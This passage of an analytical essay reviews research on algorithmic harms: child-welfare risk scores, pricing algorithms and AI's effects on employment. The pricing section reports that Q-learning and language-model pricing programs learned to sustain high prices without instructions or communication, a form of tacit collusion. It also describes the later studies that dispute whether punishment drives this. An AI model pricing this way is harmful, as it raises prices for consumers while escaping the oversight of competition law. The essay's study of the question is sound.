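and one result demonstrates its value. The proportion of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20 per cent among discretionary reports. On its own this might look like an effect of the tool, but the proportion also fell by 18.4 per cent among abuse reports, so nearly all of the change probably had another cause.

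The evaluation also found fewer repeat reports and fewer removals from home within six months. The comparison group gives less assurance here, because it works only if the two kinds of report would otherwise have changed in parallel, and the last year of the data fell in the COVID-19 pandemic. School closures could easily have affected reports of truancy and neglect differently from reports of serious injury. The county's summary also relies on the fall in removals being statistically significant for discretionary reports but not for abuse reports, which doesn't test whether the two changes differed from each other.

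Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided these problems by running a randomised trial in an unnamed Colorado county. The tool came from the same research centre that developed Allegheny's. A team of about five social workers reviewed each report and could consult the score for a random selection of the 4,681 families in the trial. The score again predicted removal from home, but it used only past child-welfare records that the workers could already see.

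Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. This is the strongest evidence that such a tool can protect children. Grimon and Mills randomised which reports came with a score and took the injury data from hospitals, so the outcome didn't depend on which families the agency chose to visit. The trial is part of a research programme led by two of the designers of Allegheny's tool, but Grimon and Mills registered the trial's design in advance.

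Oddly, the teams did not investigate high-scoring children any more often. Grimon and Mills conclude from the teams' discussion notes that the score saved them effort in searching the family's history and helped them focus on recent changes. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of such an influence in another Colorado county, Douglas. The researchers transcribed recordings of 41 meetings held during a separate randomised trial. The meetings covered 207 reports, and in some of them the team had access to a similar score. Staff mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range and explained away those they disagreed with. The researchers found only two instances of staff changing a decision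 because of a high score.

Such transcripts help explain why a trial might find only a small effect, but they would not show the kind of influence that Grimon and Mills propose. If a score changes which questions a team asks, the team may reach a different decision without anyone voicing a change of mind. Detecting this influence would require comparing these meetings with similar ones that had no score.

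### How the studies can disagree without any being wrong

Several studies measured the racial gap in investigations, and their estimates differ. Cheng and colleagues estimated that workers using the tool reduced the gap by 55 per cent compared with the tool alone, and by 20 per cent compared with workers before the tool. In the county's second evaluation, the gap was 32 per cent smaller than before the tool, but the reduction was not statistically significant. A separate analysis by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which the county's summary also reports, found a 46 per cent reduction.

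The results vary partly because the studies use different counterfactuals, cover different years and prepare their data differently. Cheng and colleagues' paper implies that investigation rates rose by 9 to 12 points for both groups after the launch, while De-Arteaga and her co-authors found the overall rate stable. GroupLens takes its numbers from a later extended analysis instead of the original paper, so the comparison with earlier years is best treated as approximate.

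A less obvious difference lies in what the researchers held constant. Cheng and her co-authors compared all Black children with all White children. The county's evaluators compared children who were similar in other respects, including their risk score. Suppose two groups of children are in equal danger, but one has thicker files, so 60 per cent of that group score high compared with 30 per cent of the other. Staff investigate 80 per cent of high scorers and 20 per cent of low scorers, and pay no attention to group. The investigation rates are then

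0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 per cent

0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 per cent

The overall gap is 18 points, but it is zero among children with the same score, so an evaluator who adjusts for the score will report no disparity.

Both numbers are valid. The adjusted gap measures whether staff treat children with the same score alike, while the overall gap includes the effect of the files, which is what worried Eubanks and Gerchick and colleagues. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that among families with a correct score in the mandatory range, the investigation rate was unrelated to neighbourhood poverty. This is one of their more reassuring results, but it also leaves out the effect of the files. It does not answer Eubanks because it does not show whether poverty had helped to put those families in that range.

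The Colorado trial does not test her argument either. Workers in both groups had the same child-welfare records, and the tool did not use the wider public-service data she objected to. Hospital records also can't measure the fear or disruption that an investigation causes in a family whose child was never in danger.

In its summary, the county compares its evaluation with Rittenhouse and colleagues' analysis and an early version of Grimon and Mills's paper on the Colorado trial. It describes a "striking alignment" because racial disparities fell in all three. The agreement is real evidence about investigations, but the case that disparities in harm to children fell has since become weaker. The summary marks a 56 per cent reduction in hospitalisation disparities as statistically significant, but Grimon and Mills say in the February 2026 version that their estimates for disparities in harm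 do not meet the usual threshold. They advise particular caution about the results for Black children, who made up only 4 per cent of the sample.

### From one county to the welfare state

Besides the Allegheny tool, Eubanks's book covered an automated benefits system in Indiana and a database for allocating housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, and she treated all three as signs of how the state now deals with poor people. The later research on Allegheny supports part of that broader claim. Records that over-represent users of public services can raise those people's scores wherever an agency relies on such records, because the effect comes from how the data are collected. The size of the effect will vary by agency.

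Similar tools have had different effects on staff decisions. Decisions moved towards the scores after the launch in Allegheny but not in the Colorado trial, although children's outcomes improved in Colorado. Allegheny had a mandatory label that supervisors could override, whereas the Colorado teams could ignore the score altogether. Either Allegheny's label or the Colorado teams' group discussion might explain the difference, but there are too few sites to tell which.

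Allegheny is also unusual in that researchers studied it largely because it gave them access, whereas they studied Robodebt because it had failed. Cheng and colleagues note that other agencies are often reluctant to disclose even public information, and that Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped privately developed tools after brief trials because of high error rates and secrecy. An agency willing to publish its model and admit to a software fault may well run its tool more carefully than most, so findings from Allegheny could understate the problems elsewhere. A survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare by 2021.

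To extend the argument to other agencies, researchers would need to know at least which records each score uses, how free staff are to ignore it, and what a high score leads to. The effect of a high score can reverse the argument even within one county. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes another Allegheny tool, which assesses people seeking housing help. It uses many of the same kinds of records, including child welfare, jail and health services, to predict outcomes such as a jail stay or repeated emergency-room visits. A high score on this tool can help someone get housing, so people who have avoided public services and have few records may be at a disadvantage.

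## Pricing algorithms: a simulated harm looked for in real markets

Robodebt and the Allegheny tool were already in use when researchers began to study their effects. Economists first produced the harm from pricing software in a simulated market, and strong evidence from real markets came later.

The suspected harm is algorithmic collusion, a term for several ways in which pricing algorithms may weaken competition (Fisher, 2025). Economists worry most about the version in which rival firms each run their own program, and the programs settle on high prices without being instructed to and without exchanging messages. Customers would see only an ordinary price and have no reason to suspect a problem. Investigators would find no emails or secret meetings, and competition law mostly targets explicit agreements.

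### Two programs in a simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses simulation partly because collusion is hard to detect from market data and firms rarely disclose how their software works. The simulated market has two sellers of similar products. In each round, the sellers' programs simultaneously choose prices from a list of 15. The list runs from just below the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in that round by changing its price alone, to just above the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit. A formula for customer demand then determines sales. The programs are not given this formula and receive only their own profit and the prices that both sellers charged in the last round.

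Each program uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. It keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the sellers might have charged last time (15 × 15 = 225) and a column for each price it could charge next, which makes 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program updates the one cell it has just used:

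new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. Because the estimate includes future profit, a price cut that wins customers today can still get a low estimate if the rival usually cuts its own price afterwards.

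The programs begin by choosing prices at random. Random choices gradually become rarer, and the programs increasingly pick whichever price has the highest estimate. A session ends when neither program has changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the experiment and measured the outcome with an index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

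A value of 0 means that the sellers earn the competitive profit, and 1 means that they earn as much as a perfect cartel. In the basic market, each seller earns about 0.22 per round at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. If the programs end up earning 0.32 each, then

Δ = (0.32 − 0.22) / (0.34 − 0.22) = 0.10 / 0.12 ≈ 0.83

so they have gained about 83 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and the speed at which random choices fade. The average Δ ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. In their main experiment it was 85 per cent, and it fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

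Economists do not count high prices alone as collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. In collusion, sellers keep prices high because undercutting would provoke a response that makes it unprofitable. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let it return to its learned strategy. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next round. In most cases, both were back at their old prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the total profit of the program that made it in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically by 3 or 4 per cent. Calvano and colleagues interpreted the other program's response as a punishment.

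They also removed the conditions that collusion needs. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot respond to a price cut, made only modest extra profits. When they lowered δ to 0.35, so that future losses counted for much less, the average Δ fell to 16 per cent.

### Objections to the simulation

With middling settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to learn, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that this was slow, but pointed out that profits began to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs before using them. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), an experiment on handing pricing over to software, also describes Q-learning in a live market as impractical.

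Training pricing programs in advance only partly prepares them to collude with new partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, Δ dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that methods more advanced than Q-learning can reach collusive prices much faster in the same kind of market, though only in some runs.

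The market was also far simpler than a real one. For example, it left out lasting changes in one firm's costs, which would make a rival unsure whether a price cut was cheating or a response to cheaper supplies. When Calvano and colleagues let one competitor enter and leave at random, Δ fell below 60 per cent, and undercutting became profitable in a sizable fraction of cases. Both sellers also ran the same algorithm, which is still true of almost all research in this field, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of pricing by a mix of language models.

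A further objection is that high prices can result from a program never evaluating the other prices it could have charged, without any strategy towards its rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, summarise a result by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes about programs that optimise only for immediate profit. If such a program updates its estimate only for the price it charged, prices can stay high. If it also works out what every other price would have earned, prices fall to the competitive level.

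Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also cite den Boer and colleagues, who showed that the pattern of cut, response and recovery can arise from strategies that are not punishment schemes. To find out what caused the pattern, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then switched off learning and examined the finished tables. Prices again settled well above the competitive level, and the rival again responded to a forced price cut by cutting its own price. But in 960 of the pairs, the rival also cut its price after the researchers forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of starting prices led back to the same long-run prices, so recovery would have followed any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found the same property in 92 per cent of their sessions, and had taken it as a sign that the programs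 restart cooperation after any deviation.

Two further tests are harder to reconcile with the idea that punishment keeps prices high. In one, a scripted rival kept its price high until someone undercut it, then priced low forever. Seventy-seven per cent of the trained programs undercut this rival within four rounds. In the other, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan for each program against its own partner's fixed strategy. A one-round cut usually lost money, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best plan earned an average of 17.5 per cent more than the program's current strategy. On this account, prices stayed high because random experimentation had ended and neither program had tried the better plan.

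I find this persuasive against the claim that punishment keeps prices high, at least for this algorithm. The size of the gain is less certain. Calvano and colleagues had calculated an average loss of only 0.2 per cent from not playing the best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation counted only one-step changes, but that is their reading of the procedure. When they trained five pairs until behaviour stabilised, as in the original experiment, the gain shrank to 10.4 per cent. Finding the best plan also required complete knowledge of the partner's table, which a real competitor would not have, so prices could remain high for a long time even without the threat of punishment.

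Pricing programs built on large language models avoid the problem of slow learning because the models have already been trained on a great deal of human writing, presumably including advice about pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that such programs quickly reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets. It identified concern about price wars as one contributing factor. It also found that seemingly innocuous phrases in the instructions substantially changed how high prices went. It is therefore hard to say how often the same thing would happen in real shops, because that depends on how each firm words its instructions.

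### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first empirical study of how competition changes when many firms adopt pricing software. The researchers chose German petrol stations because Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, which produced detailed data on price changes. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it.

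In an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain how they inferred adoption. They looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's behaviour: how many times a day it changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met the test. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software. This timing supports the method, although it will still have misclassified some stations.

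Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because stations that buy new software may differ in other ways. A station with an ambitious manager might have raised its margins anyway. The researchers therefore focused on the influence of each brand's headquarters, which may subsidise new technology for its stations. They could not observe headquarters' decisions, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy. This share helps predict whether a station will adopt, and it has little to do with that station's own manager. The method assumes that headquarters affects margins only by encouraging adoption. If a brand introduced another profitable change at the same time, the estimate would wrongly attribute the effect of that change to the software.

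Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, in which case they were almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. These are percentages of the margin, not of the pump price. A 40 per cent increase would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to 11.2 cents. In an early draft of the study, the estimates were 9 per cent overall and 28 per cent in markets with two stations.

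The most informative comparison is with stations that had no local competitor, where Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins. Better demand prediction alone should have raised margins there too, so the result suggests that the software weakened competition. Where all stations had adopted the software, each also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov call this "somewhat analogous" to punishment or price-matching. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand in the study.

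### Higher margins without learned collusion

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows how sellers can end up with higher prices when some firms change their prices faster than others, even if no seller's software has learned to collude.

Suppose that two sellers have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to

12 − 2 × (its own price) + (the rival's price)

If both choose a price at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. A cartel would charge 6 and earn 36 each. Now give seller B software that responds at once to every change in A's price by choosing whatever price is most profitable for B. If A cuts its price, B will follow part of the way, so A wins fewer customers than before and has less reason to cut. A's best price is now 4.29, and B responds with 4.07. They earn about 32.1 and 33.2, and the index comes to

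Δ = (32.65 − 32) / (36 − 32) ≈ 0.16

B's software has no memory and does not punish anyone. It responds to the current price with whatever price earns the most at that moment, yet both sellers charge more and Δ is above zero. The increase in this example is small, but Gelman (2026), in *What's 'algorithmic coercion'*, quotes MacKay as saying that prices can go so high that consumers would be better off if the firms colluded. MacKay added that his research did not explore which companies do this.

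The German results count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which one fast seller is enough to raise everyone's prices, because margins did not rise when only some of the stations in a small market adopted pricing algorithms. But Brown and MacKay also show that if all firms use fast automated pricing, they can sustain collusive prices without the usual collusive strategies. This fits the German results, including the quick responses to price cuts, which might come from a price-matching rule that a programmer deliberately wrote.

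Competition could also weaken when rival firms use the same software supplier. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) describes how firms whose algorithms share data or components make similar predictions, which leaves each firm less uncertain about what its rivals will charge. Assad and colleagues could not observe whether neighbouring petrol stations had bought the same program. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out.

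The German study is good evidence that a harm of this general kind occurs, but it does not confirm that the harm arises in the way Calvano and colleagues simulated. Their simulation showed that pricing programs can reach high prices without instructions or communication, so regulators could no longer assume that collusion needs an agreement. It also proposed learned punishment as the mechanism, although later work has weakened that claim. Finally, it gave field researchers a pattern to look for: margins rise where programs compete with each other, and price cuts bring quick responses. None of this work shows how many real markets are affected.

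Identifying the mechanism in a real market would probably require access to the pricing programs. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could order firms to hand over their algorithms and then test them in a replica of the industry. These tests could draw on the later audit by forcing prices up as well as down and pairing each program with one it had not competed against before. If the rival program reacted the same way to an increase as to a cut, its response to the cut would be poor evidence of punishment. Other researchers would still have to check that the replica behaved like the industry.

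### Rental software in court

The best-known legal dispute over pricing algorithms involves RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants sued RealPage and many of its customers, alleging that the software used confidential information from competing landlords to keep rents high. If the allegation is right, the software did not need to learn to collude, because the landlords' information passed through a shared supplier.

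Landlords who use pricing software could charge higher rents without coordinating. Calder-Wang and Kim name both possibilities in the title of their study, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals: Efficiency Gains or Price Coordination?* Software that predicts demand more accurately should recommend higher rents when flats are scarce and lower rents when many are empty, so rising rents during a housing shortage are weak evidence of coordination. Stronger evidence would be that landlords who shared the software kept rents up while flats stood empty and other landlords cut their rents.

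So far the litigation has produced settlements rather than findings. In May 2026, a federal judge approved an agreement between RealPage and the Department of Justice (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing but must stop using confidential, non-public information to help landlords set rents.

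On 15 October another judge approved settlements totalling $359.9 million between tenants and 41 property companies. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish news report, adds that the settlements did not cover RealPage and that the tenants' case against it continues. The tenants' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), said in their July notice that the settling companies denied all wrongdoing and that the court had not decided who was right.

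The settlement total is a poor measure of how much tenants overpaid. Companies may settle a weak case to avoid the cost of a trial, and tenants may accept less than they lost because they could lose in court. The settlements also leave the central facts in dispute, whereas the Robodebt inquiry published findings about what officials knew and did.

The agreement with the Department of Justice would also do little about the harm in the original simulation. The simulated pricing programs used only past prices that both sellers could see, and shared no confidential information. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries a firm that independently adopts pricing software does not break competition law, even if its competitors do the same and prices rise.

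## AI and employment: economic models against payroll records

When a firm stops hiring trainees, nobody is dismissed, and the people who would have got those jobs never find out. Each manager may also have a sensible reason for leaving a post empty. If AI is reducing employment in this way, the harm will show up only in records that cover many firms. Economists now have several years of such records, along with models of how AI could eventually affect productivity and wages. The models' results range from a barely noticeable gain to a collapse in pay, depending on their assumptions.

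### Acemoglu's small number

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI will add to productivity over ten years. Under this theorem, making one part of the economy more efficient raises total productivity by the size of the improvement multiplied by that part's share of the economy. Here the parts are tasks:

gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving = 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

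The share is low because Acemoglu counted only tasks that firms could profitably automate within the decade, out of the 19.9 per cent that AI could affect. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), which reports an experiment on translation, traces the cost saving to an average gain of 27 per cent in two earlier studies, multiplied by labour's 57 per cent share of costs. (That product is 15.4 per cent, not 14.4, and would bring the total to 0.71 per cent.)

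Doubling both inputs would quadruple the gain to about 2.6 per cent. A follow-up with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), goes much further. It tested people on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time they took by 8 per cent. From this it projected an average productivity boost of 175.1 per cent for the decade, which gives

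19.9% × 175.1% × 57% ≈ 20%

or thirty times Acemoglu's result.

Faster models explain only part of the increase. The calculation applies the gain to all 19.9 per cent of tasks, dropping the condition that automation must be profitable. It also uses a productivity boost where the formula needs a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Someone who becomes 175 per cent more productive needs 36 per cent of the time (1/2.75) to do the same work, so the saving is 64 per cent. Using that saving gives a total of about 7 per cent, or about 1.7 per cent if the calculation also uses Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent of tasks.

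The experiment is still good evidence that Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving is too low for newer models, at least on well-defined tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that he expected smaller savings on complex tasks that depend on context. There is less evidence about his 4.6 per cent estimate for the share of tasks. AI use at work has spread quickly, but usage surveys can't confirm or refute that estimate because they count workers who consult a chatbot once a week without automating any task.

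*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the estimate leaves out AI's effect on research. That effect could double the rate of productivity growth if more fields could make advances with computing power. The omission is serious because faster invention compounds year after year, whereas a cost saving happens once. The size of the effect is hard to predict because, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* points out, research steps that are hard to automate could delay all the others.

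Even a correct productivity estimate is not enough to work out how many jobs AI destroys or creates. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also makes production cheaper, which can increase demand for labour in the remaining tasks. Whether employment rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

### Whether human tasks have a maximum complexity

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines take over more tasks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the work humans do. The model ranks tasks by how much computation a machine would need to perform them. As technology improves, a frontier moves up the ranking, and machines can do every task below it.

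In one case, the ranking has no top. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model, describes a scenario in which task complexity follows a Pareto distribution, a curve with an endless tail of ever harder tasks. The share of tasks left to people is then

x^(−k)

where x is the frontier, measured relative to the simplest task, and k sets how quickly harder tasks become rarer. If x grows by a constant percentage each year, the share left to people shrinks by a constant percentage and never reaches zero. For example, if it halves every ten years, people still have 3 per cent of tasks after fifty years.

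Wages can be high even when people do only a small share of tasks. When machines make everything else abundant, the work that only people can do becomes scarce, and employers compete for it. Automation also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, so the outcome depends on whether the stock of machines grows fast enough to offset this. Korinek and Suh find that automation can greatly affect wages well before it is complete.

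In the other case, the complexity of human tasks has a limit. Once the frontier passes that limit, machines can do every task, and workers compete with them in all of them. If a machine does a day's work for £5, an employer has no reason to pay a person more. The model's baseline AGI scenario reaches this point within 20 years and its aggressive scenario within five. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* says these dates match the range given by Hinton, a pioneer of AI research. The dates are therefore assumptions that the model does not test.

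Korinek and Suh justify the limit by pointing out that the human brain has finite computing capacity. This is a reasonable argument for some limit on what a person can do, but it does not show when machines will reach that limit at an affordable price, or whether customers will accept a machine in every role. Some may want a human nurse or priest regardless of what a machine can do.

Current data cannot show whether wages will eventually collapse, because they cover only tasks that machines can already do. In two hypothetical economies, the share of tasks left to people halves over ten years, then halves again over the next ten. In the first, it keeps halving every decade. In the second, the hardest human task is only slightly beyond what machines can do in year 20, and people have no tasks left by year 25. A researcher who counted automated tasks in year 20 would get the same number in both.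 Wages could also have risen in both, so two decades of rising wages would be weak evidence against a later collapse.

### Young workers in American payroll records

ADP runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million American employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used its records to follow a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, based on ratings of how much a language model could help with each task.

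From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups. It grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young employment in exposed jobs therefore stood

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19 per cent

below where it would have been had it kept pace. The same measure gave 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and base pay hardly reacted.

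The 19 per cent figure does not depend on a statistical model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used regressions to check other explanations, and these estimates are much less certain. In firms with records back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 25 points. When they accounted for interest rates, remote work and the share of workers with a degree, the estimated fall shrank to 8 points, with an interval from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3.

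Most of that reduction comes from adjusting for education. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so something else that hurt graduates, such as an oversupply, could look like an effect of AI. But if AI replaces the kind of written, standardised knowledge that people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Researchers can't use the regression to distinguish between these two possibilities.

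Better evidence for AI as the cause comes from data on how people use Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly had Claude do tasks for them. The first release of the data showed no such decline in occupations where people mainly used Claude to assist their own work, but the pattern was mixed in later releases. The link between automation and falling employment also weakened steadily with workers' age. A rise in interest rates would not obviously produce this combination. However, Claude itself classified the conversations, and one company's users may not be typical.

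It is also unclear how far the result extends. In their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and that some of the trends began before generative AI. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) used government records and found fewer early-career hires in exposed industries. The effect was apparently immediate after ChatGPT's release, but there were also some signs of shifts around the start of the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the claim that AI caused the decline.

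### Remote work as a rival explanation

The pandemic also moved many office jobs into people's homes. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that this made junior workers less attractive to employers. A firm hires a trainee partly as an investment, expecting the trainee to learn and become more valuable. If remote work slows learning and takes up more of a senior colleague's time, the investment is worth less. In one study they cite, engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3 per cent more feedback on their work.

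The effects of remote work and AI are difficult to separate because both affect many of the same occupations. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom. A study that measures exposure to only one may attribute the other's effects to it.

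Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared how hiring changed relative to 2019 across occupations with different exposure to AI and remote work. When they analysed the two exposures separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. On the remote-work scale, that increase is roughly the difference between a carpenter and a financial analyst. When they included both exposures together, the remote-work estimate persisted, but the AI estimate shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

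Such a test tends to favour whichever cause the researchers measured better. The remote-work measure came from actual job advertisements, while the AI measure came from a language model's judgement of what AI could do. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and found that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. But their simulations assumed random errors, and the ratings could be systematically wrong, for instance by overstating AI's role in jobs where firms have been slow to adopt it.

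Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that had advertised remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than comparable firms. These advertisements are stronger evidence of remote work than a list of jobs that people could do from home. They had no equally broad record of which firms had adopted AI.

Lambert and Schindler's results are hard to reconcile fully with the payroll study. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, their estimate fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. The payroll study counted young employees, whereas Lambert and Schindler calculated the junior share of new hires. If a firm hires more senior people without hiring fewer juniors, the junior share falls but the number of young workers stays the same.

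The timing of the decline in junior hiring also doesn't establish whether AI or remote work caused it. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* uses Lambert and Schindler's chart to date the decline to early 2022, months before ChatGPT, but Lambert and Schindler place the downward break in late 2022. The newsletter also suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine pieces that software could handle. If so, remote work and AI reinforced each other, and dividing the decline between them would be somewhat artificial.

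### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on chatbot adoption, which the other studies lacked. In late 2024 they surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. Of the 115,000 people invited, about 25,000 answered, from 7,000 workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours through December 2024, then compared how adopters and non-adopters fared before and after chatbots arrived.

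The Danish study found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and its confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2 per cent. Early-career employment had also declined in exposed occupations in Denmark, but firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut it any more than other firms. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring junior workers.

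Comparing workplaces that adopted AI with those that did not can miss some of its effects on employment. About 40 per cent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them anyway, so the non-adopting workplaces were not free of AI. Firms in either group could also have stopped recruiting trainees because they expected AI to do the work soon. The records end two years after ChatGPT's release, before firms could use the more capable models of 2025 and 2026.

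The survey did find changes in the work itself. About 8 per cent of chatbot users whose employers had taken no initiative had taken on new tasks because of the technology, compared with roughly 17 per cent where employers promoted it. These new tasks included drafting material with AI, checking its output and writing rules for its use. Most users (85 per cent) said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. The content of their jobs could therefore change while their hours stayed the same, and payroll records would not show the change.

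*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a field study in customer support in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised productivity, with much larger gains for novices than for experienced staff. They interpreted this partly as the assistant passing on the best workers' methods. The productivity gain alone is not enough to predict whether a firm would hire more novices, since they now learn faster, or fewer, since each can handle more customers.

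### Why a gap does not give the total

Both the payroll study and the Danish study compare groups of workers. These comparisons usefully remove factors that affect both groups equally, such as a recession, but they also remove any effect of AI that both groups share.

Suppose that without AI there would be 100 jobs in exposed occupations and 100 in others. In all three cases below, AI reduces employment in exposed occupations by 20 per cent relative to the others.

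| What AI does to demand for all workers | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Gap | Change in total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 100 | 20% | −20 |
| Raises it by 25% | 100 | 125 | 20% | +25 |
| Lowers it by 20% | 64 | 80 | 20% | −56 |

If c is the effect common to both groups and s is the extra loss in exposed jobs, the comparison gives

(1 + c)(1 − s) / (1 + c) = 1 − s

and c disappears. AI could be creating jobs overall or destroying them, and the gap would be 20 per cent either way.

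The gap between exposed and other jobs can also widen because people move from one group to the other. If each group starts with 100 jobs and ten young people who would have become programmers become electricians instead, exposed jobs fall to 90 and other jobs rise to 110. The gap is then 18 per cent, although nobody is out of work. These changes are close to those in the ADP records, but this is partly a coincidence. The example assumes groups of equal size, whereas exposed occupations began with about 57 per cent of young workers. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 per cent while employment at all ages rose by about 6 per cent. Neither figure measures the effect of AI, because nobody knows what employment would have been without it.

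Aggregate records limit how much AI can have harmed employment so far. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve summary, finds a link between AI exposure and falling employment only for younger workers, and infers only a slight effect on total unemployment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the early evidence as mixed, with effects concentrated on certain jobs and on junior workers. It cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent.

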